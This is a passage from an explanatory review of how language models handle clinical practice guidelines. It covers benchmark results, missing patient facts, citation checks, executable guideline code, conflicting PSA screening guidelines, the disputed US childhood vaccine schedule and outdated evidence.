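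Newer models have improved on MedGUIDE only modestly. On *MedGUIDE*'s weighted accuracy, which gives more credit for questions with more options, GPT-4.1 scored 62.5% without the tree and 76.0% with it. *Latent Decision Flow Rewards for Clinical Guideline Reasoning* (2026) reports 70.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 67.2% for Gemini 3.7 Flash. Faulty questions are a plausible part of the reason a strong model from 2026 does no better than this. *Scalable Evaluation* supports that explanation, since Gemini 3.8 Flash rarely made mistakes there when it had the right excerpt. Its cases went through repeated checks against the source text, and its grader accepted reasonable alternatives.

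### A therapy manual with gray areas

*CARE-RAG* (Potluri, Rasgon and colleagues, 2025) moved the test from cancer to psychotherapy, using Written Exposure Therapy, a brief treatment for post-traumatic stress disorder with a step-by-step manual. The researchers wrote 18 multiple-choice questions, ten yes-or-no questions and five open ones, and gave each to 20 models under three conditions: with the right passages, with a mix of right and misleading passages, and with only misleading passages.

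Most models got every multiple-choice question right. They did worse on the yes-or-no questions, where GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 70%, Claude Opus 4.1 scored 80% and the much smaller GPT-4o-mini scored 90%. Potluri and colleagues report that errors persisted even when the model had the right passages, but their published scores don't separate the three conditions, so they don't show how many errors came from the misleading text. There were also too few questions for the differences between models to mean much.

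A psychologist certified in the therapy and a psychiatrist reviewed the errors and found that the questions models missed concerned gray areas in the manual. For example, many models answered that the therapist may give feedback on the patient's writing in the first session. Therapists typically don't comment on the content at that point, but they can mention how long the patient wrote or whether the handwriting was legible. The reviewers thought a model could easily fail that question and still behave correctly in a session. So the study does show models misreading a manual, but mostly in ways that a careful human might too.

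### Facts that nobody gave the model

A model can't apply a recommendation to a patient without the relevant details. Suppose a doctor asks whether to give corticosteroids for severe pneumonia and doesn't mention an influenza test. The model should either ask about influenza or state that its advice assumes the patient doesn't have it. *Do LLMs Know What to Ask and When?* (2026) points out that a model must first recognize what information is missing, because otherwise it won't ask for it.

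Yang and Wu (2026), in *Decide, Ask, or Defer*, tested whether models notice when facts about a patient are missing. They revealed 25%, 50%, 75% or all of the facts about each of 50 invented patients. The model could make a diagnosis, ask for one more fact or hand the case to a clinician, and the prompt did not indicate how much was missing.

Gemini 3.7 Flash made a diagnosis 92% of the time whether it had three quarters of the facts or all of them, which may be fine for easy cases. Qwen 3.8 27B was too hesitant to diagnose. It asked for more information in 80% of cases when it had a quarter of the facts, and in 50% when it had all of them. GPT-5.6 Terra handed cases to a clinician more often than Gemini did. In 137 of the 200 situations, at least two of the three models chose different actions when given the same information.

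Asking for facts also had limited benefit. When Qwen chose which fact to request, it then made a diagnosis 67.6% of the time, compared with 57.1% when it received a random fact. The difference was borderline statistically significant, and the extra diagnoses were not reliably correct. The task was to diagnose synthetic patients, not to follow a guideline, so the results may not apply to treatment decisions.

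It is unsettled whether simple instructions help. Yang and Wu cite a 2024 experiment, MediQ, in which telling models to ask follow-up questions made their diagnoses worse. *KMed-31B Technical Report* (2026), on a medical model, describes a prompt that told models to identify missing information when it "could materially change the answer", to ask focused questions and to state their assumptions. All four models the developers tried scored higher with the prompt on HealthBench Professional, a set of open-ended medical tasks for which physicians wrote the marking criteria. The scores were still higher after an adjustment for longer answers. These models are newer than MediQ's, and their prompt is more selective about when to ask questions.

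Selectivity matters because a doctor won't put up with a system that asks about everything. *When to Stop Asking* (2026) notes that few evaluations check whether the missing information could still change the conclusion. A guideline often makes this clear. If the pneumonia is severe, the model needs the influenza result because it determines whether the panel's suggestion applies. If the pneumonia is nonsevere, the panel recommends against corticosteroids whatever the influenza result, so asking for it would waste the doctor's time.

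### Misread conditions and cutoffs

Some errors happen even when the model has both the patient's details and the right guideline text. Examples include ClinicBot's mistake about prediabetes, the prostate tool's misreading of a PSA threshold, and the misread age limit in the stroke study.

*Scalable Evaluation* found the same kind of error in much newer models. Gemini 3.8 Flash gave few wrong answers when it had the right excerpt. Some of these relied on a striking feature of the case instead of the numeric cutoff in the text, and others delayed or hedged on an action that the guidance called for immediately. Some of the rest were due to strict marking of minor details, such as a screening test before treatment.

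A model can let its general impression of a patient override a guideline's cutoffs, as an invented case shows. A man with pneumonia is sitting up and joking with the nurse, and his blood pressure is normal. He is also breathing 32 times a minute, has infection in several lobes and has a low platelet count. A model relying on its general impression would call his pneumonia nonsevere and advise against corticosteroids. But he meets three minor criteria in the panel's definition, which makes his pneumonia severe, so the correct advice is to give them.

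Many thresholds also apply to a score that someone has to calculate first. In Zhao and colleagues' laboratory reports, the systems earned an average of 39.2% of the points for noticing that a score could be calculated, calculating it and interpreting it. Ordinary software can easily compare a number with a cutoff, which is one reason to move such steps out of the language model.

Applying a full guideline is harder than applying an excerpt. *Scalable Evaluation* includes 731 pairs of cases for which the US and international editions of the reference give different advice. Even when given the full text of the correct edition, the models averaged 82.4% on the US cases and 77.0% on the international ones.

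### When memory and the text disagree

When a guideline conflicts with what a model learned in training, the model may ignore the guideline, or it may give up a correct answer because the text is wrong. ClashEval, a 2024 experiment, demonstrated the second failure by altering facts, including drug doses, in the documents given to models. The models often dropped a correct answer in favor of the altered one, though they were less likely to do so when the altered value was wildly implausible.

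The final answer usually isn't enough to show how the model reached it. *Does RAG Know When Retrieval Is Wrong?* (2026) explains that a model that gives the right answer may have used the retrieved text, rejected a false statement in it, or relied on memory. To tell which happened, researchers have to change the text and see whether the answer changes.

*Scalable Evaluation* tested this on 630 cases for which the advice had changed between December 2025 and September 2026. Seven Gemini models averaged 70.9% from memory and often gave the superseded advice. Their scores rose by an average of 15.0 points when they were given the updated text, but every model fell well below its score from memory when given the outdated text. Giving the models the wrong regional edition also lowered their scores sharply. Current models therefore mostly follow the text they receive, so an outdated guideline left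 in the corpus is more dangerous than no guideline.

A model's trained habits are easier to see when it isn't given the guideline text. On international cases, models sometimes mentioned the British emergency number or National Health Service pathways while applying American diagnostic thresholds. A British doctor could easily mistake such an answer for local advice.

The first failure, holding on to old advice, is less common but hard to eliminate. In *Large language models show systematic failures in incorporating evolving medical knowledge*, Zeng, Zhan and colleagues (2026) collected 1,709 changes between successive versions of guidelines. They gave 14 models the old recommendation together with evidence from the new guideline and asked for the current advice. An automated judge assessed whether each answer recognized the change, was clinically correct, and included everything that had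 changed.

| Model | Recognized the change (%) | Clinically correct (%) | Fully applied the change (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 98.0 | 91.6 | 77.9 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 94.1 | 84.1 | 59.6 |
| MedGemma-27B | 94.1 | 82.6 | 60.4 |
| Qwen3-4B | 90.8 | 80.2 | 58.5 |

An answer stating that the American Thoracic Society now suggests corticosteroids for severe pneumonia would recognize the change from 2019. It would not fully apply the change if it left out the influenza exception or presented the suggestion as a strong recommendation. Similar errors were common in Zeng and colleagues' results, where answers left out qualifiers or gave the wrong strength of recommendation or the wrong group of patients.

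Qwen3-4B gave the old advice outright less often, in 5.9% of its answers. The rate was 10.7% when the panel had changed only the strength of a recommendation or the certainty of its evidence. The old recommendation was in the prompt, so the model may have copied it from there instead of remembering it from training.

Zeng and colleagues then told Qwen3-4B to give the updated text priority over the old. The share of answers containing old advice fell from 5.9% to 4.3%, and clinical correctness rose by 2.4 points, but the share that fully applied the change rose only from 58.5% to 59.3%. The larger problem seems to be that models drop details when they restate a recommendation, not that they repeat old advice. That would explain why the instruction barely improved full application, and why longer recommendations were harder to apply in full.

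Two surgeons checked 300 of the answers, in a sample that oversampled certain types of change. They judged that 144 had not fully applied the new guidance. In 83 of those the advice was still clinically correct, and in the other 61 it was wrong.

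## Can compliance with a guideline be built in and checked?

An instruction in the prompt, like the one Zeng and colleagues gave Qwen3-4B, is the weakest way to hold a model to a guideline, because nothing enforces it. Developers can also require a citation for every claim and check the answer against the cited text. In the strongest method, ordinary software picks the branch of the guideline that fits the patient, and the model only extracts the patient's details from the notes and words the reply.

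### Do the citations support the claims?

A citation helps a doctor only if the cited text supports the claim, and often it doesn't. SourceCheckup, a 2025 audit by Wu and colleagues, found that at least half of models' answers to medical questions were not fully supported by the web pages they cited. *When fluency outpaces provenance* reports the same problem in models that used retrieval. It distinguishes whether a cited source exists, whether it supports the claim, and whether it suits the patient and the decision. Software can check the first by looking up the source. The second requires comparing the meaning of the source with that of the claim, and the third depends on factors such as the guideline's date and the patients it covers.

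*Verifiable by Construction* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested the first two on guidelines. The researchers gave 14 models 222 questions about four American guidelines, on high blood pressure, cholesterol, diabetes and the prevention of heart disease. Every model received the same retrieved sections and was told to follow each claim with a quote copied word for word. Code then checked that the quote was in the section. An automated judge, validated against human graders, decided whether the quote alone supported every point of the claim.

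| Model | Claims with a genuine quote (%) | Claims fully supported by their quotes (%) | Fully supported after a search for better quotes (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 99.1 | 78.3 | 92.8 |
| GPT-5.4 | 98.3 | 75.6 | 92.7 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 100.0 | 73.5 | 92.2 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 98.0 | 37.1 | 85.1 |
| Kimi K3 | 97.9 | 33.1 | 88.4 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 56.5 | 24.9 | 38.6 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 36.3 | 13.2 | 29.3 |

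Most models followed the instruction to quote, but some small ones did not. Only 69% of Claude Haiku 4.5's quotes matched the guideline, even after the researchers allowed for differences in formatting.

Claude Opus 5's quotes, by contrast, were genuine but usually covered only part of the claim. For example, a model might write that doctors should consider corticosteroids for severe pneumonia unless influenza caused it, but quote only the panel's main sentence. The quote is accurate, but a doctor can't use it to confirm the influenza exception.

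Zhang and colleagues searched the sections each model had received for better quotes, and the share of Claude Opus 5's claims with full support rose from 37.1% to 85.1% (last column of the table). So most of its claims were in the guideline, but the model had quoted too little of it. A developer could, with little extra work, run the same search before the doctor sees the answer and flag any claim that still lacks support. Like any faithfulness check, this search would miss an exception that the answer leaves out.

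### Correcting an answer fact by fact

Software can also try to correct the answer. Vladika, Domres and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Reliability and Explainability of Medical Question Answering Through Atomic Fact-Checking*, built a system that does this with GPT-4o and guidelines on prostate and breast cancer. GPT-4o first answers from retrieved passages, then splits the answer into single facts, typically about seven. The system searches the guidelines again for each fact. GPT-4o labels each fact true or false and rewrites the false ones, for up to three rounds, then rewrites the whole answer.

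Medically trained graders reviewed the results on four sets of questions. For the neurology set, the system searched neurology guidelines instead.

| Questions | False facts caught (%) | Flagged facts that were really false (%) | Answers improved (%) | Answers made worse (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 on prostate cancer, used to tune the system | 78 | 66 | 20 | 8 |
| 60 new ones on prostate and breast cancer | 47 | 100 | 10 | 0 |
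| 40 real cases from a hospital's tumor board | 46 | 85 | 50 | 7.5 |
| 65 on neurology | 52 | 86 | 7.7 | 3 |

The system helped most on the tumor board cases, where the first answers contained the most errors. It still missed about half of the false facts in every set except the one the researchers had tuned it on. The abstract gives a hallucination detection rate of 80%, but the detailed results range from 0% to 50%. Those percentages also rest on very few hallucinations. In the second set, about 2% of the 404 facts, or roughly eight, were hallucinations, and the system caught 38% of them.

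The check can also introduce errors. In the tumor board cases, 17% of the true facts that GPT-4o wrongly flagged became false when it rewrote them. The developers could adjust how readily the checker flagged facts by changing the number of worked examples in its prompt. It caught 44% of false facts with no examples and 78% with four, but raised false alarms rarely with none and much more often with four. They chose four, reasoning that the rewriting step could dismiss a false alarm.

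### Guidelines that a computer can run

Checking an answer after the model has written it leaves the clinical decision with the model. An executable guideline is a guideline rewritten as rules, a decision tree or program code that a computer can run on a patient's data. *What Role Can Process Mining Play in Recurrent Clinical Guidelines Issues?* traces the idea to two systems of the early 1980s: ONCOCIN, which advised on chemotherapy, and HELP, a hospital information system.

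Arden Syntax, which dates from around 1990, breaks medical knowledge into modules that each handle a single decision. A module specifies when it applies, what conditions to test and what action to take, which suits an alert about a dangerous potassium level. PROforma and several other languages of the late 1990s instead describe whole plans, with decisions and actions that run in sequence or in parallel. *Evaluation of PROforma as a language for implementing medical guidelines* describes both approaches. A 2003 comparison found that all six languages it examined could represent a guideline as such a plan, so expressive power wasn't the main obstacle.

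The rules took a lot of work to write and were hard to move between hospitals. Arden Syntax had no standard format for patient data, so every hospital had to connect each module to its own records. Programmers call this the "curly braces problem", after the brackets around the local code, and *Retrospective checking of compliance with practice guidelines for acute stroke care* describes the language as famous for it. Clinical Quality Language, a later standard from the health-data organization HL7, eases the problem by letting people write rules for a shared data format, but each hospital still has to convert its records to that format.

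Turning the prose into rules was also slow, and mistakes were common because guidelines can be ambiguous, incomplete or inconsistent, as *Extracting and transforming clinical guidelines into pathway models* explains. Someone with both medical and programming knowledge had to settle every unclear phrase, then revisit the rules whenever the panel published a new edition. *Leveraging workflow control patterns in the domain of clinical practice guidelines* cites reports of better compliance and efficiency in clinics that used executable guidelines. But few organizations had the resources to keep many guidelines in this form.

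### One recommendation as code

A NICE recommendation on suspected pancreatic cancer shows what the translation involves. It advises doctors to consider an urgent CT scan for anyone aged 60 or over who has lost weight and has at least one of seven other symptoms. In the programming language Python, it could look like this:

```python
SYMPTOMS = ["diarrhea", "back pain", "abdominal pain", "nausea",
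            "vomiting", "constipation", "new-onset diabetes"]

# weight_loss and each symptom are "yes", "no" or "unknown"
def urgent_ct(age, weight_loss, symptom):
    findings = [symptom[s] for s in SYMPTOMS]

    if age < 60 or weight_loss == "no" or all(f == "no" for f in findings):
        return "this recommendation does not apply"

    if weight_loss == "yes" and "yes" in findings:
        return "consider an urgent CT scan"

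    missing = []
    if weight_loss == "unknown":
        missing.append("weight loss")
    if "yes" not in findings:
        missing += [s for s in SYMPTOMS if symptom[s] == "unknown"]
    return "cannot decide yet; ask about: " + ", ".join(missing)
```

If a 67-year-old man's notes record that he has lost weight and has no vomiting or diarrhea, but don't mention the other five symptoms, the function returns "cannot decide yet" and lists those five. If he then reports back pain, it returns the recommendation without needing the other four answers. For a 58-year-old, it returns "does not apply" at once, without listing any symptoms to ask about.

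The "unknown" branch matters because many rule systems treat anything missing from the record as false. Gupta, Prociuk and colleagues (2026), in *Automatic Conversion of NICE Guidelines to an Executable Computational Model*, wrote this recommendation in a logic language that does this, and warn that hospital records are often incomplete. Their rule would return nothing for the 67-year-old, and his doctor wouldn't learn that one more question could have led to a scan. Missing data can also trigger a rule wrongly. Another NICE recommendation is to offer a special CT scan to people with an abnormal pancreas and no jaundice. If nobody recorded whether the patient had jaundice, the rule would treat it as absent and recommend the scan.

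Code of this kind always takes the same branch for the same inputs, and that branch is the right one if the programmer translated the recommendation correctly. A doctor can also see which condition decided the result. But the inputs aren't guaranteed to be right, because a person or a model has to decide, for example, whether "his trousers are loose" in a clinic note means weight loss. The recommendation doesn't specify how much weight or over what period, so two people could enter different values for the same patient. "Does not apply" for the 58-year-old means only that this recommendation doesn't cover him, and a doctor may still have good reason to order a scan.

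### Having a language model write the rules

Language models could do much of the work of writing rules. Gupta and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.5 translate NICE's guidance on diagnosing pancreatic and lung cancer into rules in three steps. The model first listed the medical terms in the text, then the relations between them, such as offering a test or having a symptom, and finally wrote the rules. People can inspect and correct the result of each step.

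Three clinicians compared the rules with the original text. Invented content was rare. The most common fault was a missing detail, such as the word "urgent". The model also had trouble with the order of steps, for example in a recommendation to scan before draining the bile duct. The prompt's examples all came from the pancreatic guideline, and the method worked less well on lung cancer, where the clinicians judged only about 55% of the translations fully correct.

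For 20 pancreatic cancer patients described by oncologists, the rules produced 77% of the recommendations the guideline called for, and 89% of the recommendations they produced were correct. Most of the errors arose before the rules ran, when a model extracting the patient's details sometimes missed or added some. The patients triggered about 64% of the rules, so the rest remain untested.

In *MedGuideX*, Shen, Cao and colleagues (2026) did the same thing on a much larger scale, starting with 841 guidelines from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention and the PubMed index. GPT-5.4 extracted 4,750 possible recommendations. Removing duplicates and any without a concrete condition and action left 3,796. GPT-5.4 turned each one into a decision tree and checked the tree against the guideline, and 2,800 trees passed. A conventional program then converted these trees into Python functions.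 In the final tests, 2,793 functions ran on sample inputs and agreed with their trees.

Those tests can't detect a mistake in the tree itself, and Shen and colleagues found one when they examined a single function. The guideline, on kidney infections in children, calls for a urine sample by catheter if a reliable clean-catch sample isn't possible. The function could recommend both methods at once, because it didn't give the exception priority over the general rule. This was a targeted check, so it doesn't show how many of the other functions are wrong. It does suggest that a clinician should read the rules, especially the exceptions, before anyone uses them with patients.

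### Who answers the questions in the tree?

In *CPGPrompt* (Deng, Martin and colleagues, posted in January 2026), a language model answers the question at each branch of a decision tree. A model first converts a guideline's text or flowchart into the tree, and people check and correct it. For each patient, a program starts at the top of the tree and asks GPT-4o one yes-or-no question at a time, for instance whether the patient has a sudden, extremely severe headache. "Yes" leads to an action, such as referral to the emergency department, and "no" leads to the next question. Where the guideline requires, say, two of three features, GPT-4o answers for each feature and the program counts the "yes" answers. The system logs every question and answer.

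The researchers tested it on 323 invented patients with headache, low back pain or suspected prostate cancer, and ran each test five times. They report F1 scores, which range from 0 to 1 and combine precision (the share of the system's positive answers that were right) with recall (the share of the true cases it found).

| Guideline | Refer or not (F1) | Correct pathway (F1) |
|---|---|---|
| Headache | 0.90 | 0.44 |
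| Low back pain | 1.00 | 0.72 |
| Prostate cancer | 1.00 | 0.77 |

The system never missed a patient who needed referral, which Deng and colleagues present as a safety feature. The test made that easy, because all 99 patients with back pain needed referral and a program that referred everyone would also have scored 1.00. Among the headache patients, 98 needed referral and 30 did not, and a precision of 0.82 implies that the system wrongly referred more than 20 of those 30.

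The headache results are poor partly because GPT-4o mishandled negative statements. Notes often say that a patient "denies neurological deficits", and the system tended to refer these patients anyway. Such mistakes are serious because the most urgent questions come first in the tree and a single wrong "yes" ends the process. The prostate guideline caused fewer such problems because it relies on blood test thresholds. For back pain, the system had difficulty working out from the notes how long the pain had lasted and whether it was improving. A model generated the test patients from the same trees that the system used, and real notes are messier.

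Lu, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *More Reasoning Is Not Always Better*, give the model a smaller role. Their system, MedDEx, first uses a model to fill in a form with the details the guideline needs, choosing each value from a fixed list. Code then works out the stage of the cancer and follows the decision tree to a treatment scenario. MedDEx uses the model a second time to write the plan from the guidance for that scenario alone. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 helped write the rules, which the researchers reviewed and tested before the experiments.

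They tested it on 1,000 lung cancer cases, each belonging to one of nine treatment scenarios. In one experiment, a language model and the rules received the same patient details and the correct stage. The rules chose the right scenario 79.9% of the time. The model, choosing from a list of the nine, was right 38.3% of the time, and 59.5% when the prompt also contained the guideline's criteria. Step-by-step reasoning didn't improve on that. Nine worked examples lowered the model's score to 35.4%, and taking a vote over five attempts gave 36.1%.

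The rules fell short of 100% partly because the answer key was imperfect. Software had inferred the correct scenario from keywords in the clinicians' treatment plans, and clinicians sometimes depart from guidelines. The gap between the model and the rules came mostly from patients whose cancer had spread. For them, the rules scored 86.8% and the best prompt scored 52.1%, compared with 73.5% and 69.4% for the other patients.

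The 79.9% also depends on correct inputs. When the model extracted the details itself, the same rules chose the right scenario 67.0% of the time. When the researchers replaced the form with a free-text summary and the model's own guess at the stage, the figure fell to 24.7%. Much of the rules' accuracy therefore comes from having the model fill in a form. The model's final plans also agreed better with the reference plans when it received the guidance for one scenario rather than all nine (65.5 against 49.8 on a 100-point scale).

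Lu and colleagues used only small models, with seven or eight billion parameters, so rules probably have a smaller advantage over a strong model. The advantage also varies between tests. On 7,458 cases covering 440 guidelines, MedDEx with the model Qwen3-8B reached the right conclusion 96.3% of the time, compared with 83.2% for Qwen3-8B alone. On the MedGUIDE questions, it gained less than a percentage point because several answer options could remain after the rules had run. MedDEx still used only two model calls per MedGUIDE question, while a system in which several models debate the case used about 21 and was no more accurate.

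### Training a model on the rules

Shen and colleagues used their 2,793 functions to train two small models, Qwen3.5-4B and Qwen3.5-9B, instead of running the functions for each patient. They ran each function on invented patients to produce 4,963 questions with known answers. They also created 5,028 questions in which changing one detail changes the recommendation, and trained the models on both sets.

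The larger model's average accuracy on four medical tests rose from 53.3% to 58.9%. Three of these tests ask for a diagnosis and the fourth uses exam questions, so they are weak evidence of adherence to guidelines. A more relevant test used guidelines excluded from training. The model received the guideline passage and a complete description of the patient, and had to name the recommended action. GPT-6.1 Sol wrote the cases and the correct answers.

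| Model | Correct action (%) | Correct both before and after a change that alters the advice (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 58.7 | 35.0 |
| Trained on answers GPT-5.4 wrote from the guideline text | 64.3 | 41.0 |
| MedGuideX-9B, trained on the functions' answers | 68.3 | 51.0 |

Training on answers from executed code worked better than training on answers that a model had written from the same guidelines. The gain was largest when a new fact about the patient should change the advice. But MedGuideX still chose the wrong action for nearly a third of patients, even when given the right passage. No code constrains its answers after training, so a hospital that needs the right branch of a guideline every time would do better to run the guideline code directly.

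Shen and colleagues also adapted CPGPrompt to the four medical tests, and Qwen3.5-9B's average accuracy fell by 13 points. This isn't a fair test of CPGPrompt as it was designed to be used, because in the adapted version the small model had to build a new tree for each question from three retrieved recommendations, and nobody checked the trees.

### When the system should decline to answer

A system that can't always be right can still withhold answers that are likely to be wrong. Software can easily detect some reasons to decline. ClinicBot declines when the guideline section it has selected contains too little evidence, and the CT function above declines when a needed fact is missing. A wrong recommendation is harder to detect when the model had all the information it needed.

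*CancerGUIDE* (Unell, Codella and colleagues, 2025) tested how well models follow NCCN guidelines, using the records of 121 real patients with non-small cell lung cancer. Thirteen oncologists traced each patient through the NCCN decision tree, which took about 47 minutes per patient, and recorded the recommended treatment. Eight model configurations then did the same. The best, o3 and GPT-5 at its medium reasoning setting, matched the oncologists' treatment for 36% of patients, and Llama 3.3 70B did so for 11%. The task is demanding because the records average about 55,000 characters and the answers include 48 different treatments.

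To predict which recommendations were right, the researchers ran each model several times on the same patient. A model that recommends the same treatment every time is more likely to be right, and agreement between different models is an even better sign. A simple statistical classifier combined these signals into a score for each recommendation.

The classifier's average area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC) was 0.804. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen right recommendation scores higher than a randomly chosen wrong one. Random guessing would give 0.5, and perfect separation would give 1.

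If a model is right for 36 of 100 patients, a developer using a score with an AUROC of 0.80 could set a cutoff that keeps roughly 72% of the right recommendations and rejects 72% of the wrong ones. The system would then show 44 recommendations, 26 of them right and 18 wrong, and decline to answer for the other 56 patients. Accuracy among the answers shown would rise from 36% to 59%. A stricter cutoff would raise accuracy further, but the system would decline more often. The score is useful as a warning, but it is too weak for anyone to act on a recommendation without checking it.

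The average also slightly overstates how well the method works. The highest AUROC, 0.98, was for Llama 3.3 70B, which was wrong so often that its errors were easy to predict. For DeepSeek-R1, a classifier without access to other models' answers reached only 0.58. The models probably also share some mistakes, and comparing their answers can't reveal an error they all make.

The oncologists' answers are also an imperfect standard. Two oncologists independently traced 11 of the patients and chose the same treatment for only seven. Another oncologist might therefore have accepted some of the recommendations that were counted as wrong.

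## What should a model do when guidelines conflict, are out of date or do not cover the patient?

The oncologists who traced patients through the same NCCN tree didn't always choose the same treatment. Guidelines may also disagree with each other, be older than the best evidence, or have no recommendation that fits the patient. In these cases, following the guideline is impossible or not clearly right, and a system that retrieves one plausible passage may give no sign of the problem.

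### Two guidelines on one blood test

Screening for prostate cancer with the PSA blood test is a useful example because an American and a European panel both published updated guidelines in early 2026. The American guideline is the American Urological Association's *Early Detection of Prostate Cancer* (2026). The European Association of Urology (EAU) issues the European guideline with five other societies, and EAU (2026) is its pocket version.

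| Question | American guideline | European guideline |
|---|---|---|
| When to start, average risk | Offer screening from 50 (strong); a first test at 45 to 50 is optional (conditional) | Offer testing from 50 (strong) |
| When to start, higher risk | 40 to 45 (strong) | 45, or 40 with a BRCA2 mutation (strong) |
| Next test for a 60-year-old with a PSA of 1.5 | 1 to 4 years (conditional) | Up to 8 years (weak) |
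| Life expectancy below which screening is unlikely to help | 10 years | 15 years (strong advice to stop) |
| MRI scan before a first biopsy | Optional (conditional) | Do it (strong) |
| Route for the biopsy needle | Through the rectum or the skin (conditional) | Through the skin (strong) |

The American and European panels recommend different retest intervals for a healthy 60-year-old man with no family history of prostate cancer and a PSA of 1.5 ng/mL, though neither treats that level as raised. The American panel allows 1 to 4 years between tests for people aged 45 to 70 with a PSA between 1 and 3. The European panel sets two years for men whose PSA is above 2 at age 60 and lets the others wait up to eight. His next test would be at 61 to 64 under the American guideline, but could be as late as 68 under the European one.

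The two recommendations conflict less than they appear to. Eight years is a maximum, so a test after four years satisfies both panels, and both give the interval as weak advice. In the full guideline, EAU (2026) acknowledges that the best interval is unknown and that nobody has proved the benefit of eight-year gaps across a population. The American panel cites a comparison of men whose PSA was under 2 at age 60. Those tested every two years for 15 years were diagnosed with cancer more often than unscreened men but were no less likely to die of it. That evidence supports a longer gap for this man than the 1 to 4 years the panel recommends.

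A retrieval system could easily make the conflict look worse than it is. The American panel also strongly recommends offering screening every 2 to 4 years to everyone aged 50 to 69. If the search returned only that sentence and the European interval, the doctor would see a firm rule conflicting with a loose one. The doctor would miss the option to adjust the interval, which is in the next recommendation, and the figures for a PSA of 1.5, which are in the explanatory text below it. The model could also blend the two intervals and suggest a test "every two to eight years", which neither panel recommends.

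For other patients, no answer satisfies both guidelines. If a man can expect to live another 12 years, the American panel still allows screening, while the European pocket guideline strongly recommends stopping. One passage in the full European text puts the limit at 10 to 15 years, so the model's answer could depend on which passage the search returned. For biopsies, the EAU strongly recommends inserting the needle through the skin to avoid infection, though it rates the certainty of the evidence as low. The American panel also accepts going through the rectum. The right choice then depends partly on where the doctor works and which guideline the hospital has adopted, and the model has neither fact unless someone supplies it.

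Local rules can override a guideline even when it is the only one that applies. The EAU lists the antibiotic fosfomycin as an option for biopsies through the rectum, but a footnote warns that Germany has withdrawn that use because the manufacturers did not submit the necessary data. A German doctor who received the list without the footnote would get the wrong advice.

One way to keep a model from blending guidelines is to have it answer from each one separately and then combine the answers, as Tung and colleagues did in their PSA study. But they accepted advice that agreed with either guideline, so their scores don't measure how well the system explained a disagreement. Few studies test this directly. *Scalable Evaluation* compared American and international advice, but it gave the models one edition at a time.

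### When the official source is itself in dispute

The two urology panels disagree about how to read trials, but neither disputes the other's right to issue a guideline. In the United States, there is now a dispute about who has the right to issue vaccine recommendations for children.

According to Children's Hospital of Philadelphia's *Understanding the Seismic Shift in Maintaining Access to Vaccines in the U.S.*, before 2025 the Food and Drug Administration licensed vaccines, and the Advisory Committee on Immunization Practices, a group of outside experts, worked with the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) on who should get them. The committee's decisions also affected whether insurance would pay.

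CBS News' *Trump signs order directing CDC to align with assessment* reports that in early 2026 the CDC announced a schedule that cut the number of recommended childhood immunizations from 17 to 11. The American Academy of Pediatrics and other groups sued, and in March a federal court issued a preliminary injunction, according to Techdirt's *U.S. District Court Issues Preliminary Injunction Against RFK, HHS* (2026). The Academy publishes its own schedule, which its *All About the AAP Recommended Immunization Schedule* (2026) describes as based on ongoing review of the most recent research.

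In August, while the courts were still blocking the change to the federal schedule, President Trump signed an order calling for fewer childhood vaccines (Stein, 2026, *Trump and RFK Jr. try again to upend vaccines for kids*). The order also calls for splitting the combined measles, mumps and rubella shot and presses states to loosen their requirements (Mosbergen, 2026, *What Trump’s Executive Order Could Mean for Childhood Vaccines*).

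The court had also blocked Health Secretary Robert F. Kennedy Jr.'s appointees from serving on the committee. Raymond (2026) reports in *US appeals court weighs block on Kennedy’s vaccine panel appointments* that on October 6 a government lawyer asked an appeals court to lift that block, arguing that it kept the committee from meeting. The block still stood at the hearing but may not last, since one of the judges couldn't tell what authority it was based on, according to Law360's *1st Circ. Sees Gaps In Order Halting RFK's Vaccine Advisers*.

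Two common rules for choosing sources, preferring government documents and preferring the most recent document, would both pick the schedule with 11 immunizations, which a court had halted. A model reading a stored copy can't detect the injunction, because an injunction doesn't change the schedule's text, just as a retraction doesn't change an article's. Someone has to record the legal status next to the document and keep that record current.

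Showing both sources side by side works well for PSA testing, because both panels reviewed mostly the same trials and published their grades. With the vaccine schedules, it could make two recommendations look equally well supported when they aren't. A developer could check whether each source's panel reviewed the evidence systematically, published its ratings and disclosed its members' interests. The answer should still include the federal schedule's status, because federal recommendations affect payment and state law. In September, a judge let a coalition of states pursue its own challenge, partly because the cuts could force the states to adjust their laws, according to Law360's *State Coalition Can Pursue Challenge To HHS Vax Overhaul*.

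### How old is the advice?

A guideline's publication year is a poor guide to the age of its advice. The American Urological Association's board approved its PSA guideline in February 2026, but the literature search behind it ended in December 2024. The European guideline came out a month later and includes 23-year results from the largest European screening trial, which found one fewer prostate cancer death for every 456 men screened. The American guideline gives the 16-year figure of one for every 570. A doctor who received only the American text would therefore see a lower estimate of screening's benefit.

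The cover date of the European guideline can also mislead. The EAU checks the new literature every year, but its *Prostate Cancer* guideline describes the 2026 edition as a limited update. Its list of main changes covers recommendations in seven sections, none of them on PSA screening. A system that labeled the eight-year interval "2026" would imply that the panel had reconsidered it that year.

Updating a guideline takes a lot of work. To amend the American guideline, a methodologist's search found 15,193 articles, of which 40 new studies entered the evidence base. The draft then went to 88 peer reviewers. Some panels now maintain "living" guidelines, in which they keep searching and revise individual recommendations as soon as new evidence justifies it. Doctors get updated advice sooner, but stored copies also go out of date sooner, so the retrieval system has to fetch each change promptly.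 It also needs a date for every recommendation, because one document may contain advice from several years.

Old guidelines also affect how researchers score models. Tan and colleagues kept only guidelines from 2015 onward so that CPGBench would reflect current practice, but some of its recommendations were still about ten years old when they tested GPT-5. A model could therefore lose points for giving newer and better advice, as it could with Vollmer and colleagues' answer key, which was the March 2021 oral cancer guideline.

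The trials that led the pneumonia guideline panel to reverse its advice on corticosteroids were published before the new edition, so a doctor who knew of them could reasonably have departed from the old recommendation and given the drugs. But a system that let the latest trial override the guideline would be unreliable. The corticosteroid trials disagreed, so the system's advice could have changed with each one. It is safer for the system to give the recommendation with the date of its evidence search, then list later trials separately, including any with conflicting results.

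### When the evidence is weak or the patient has several diseases

Even an up-to-date guideline may have little evidence behind much of its advice. The American PSA guideline has 35 recommendations:

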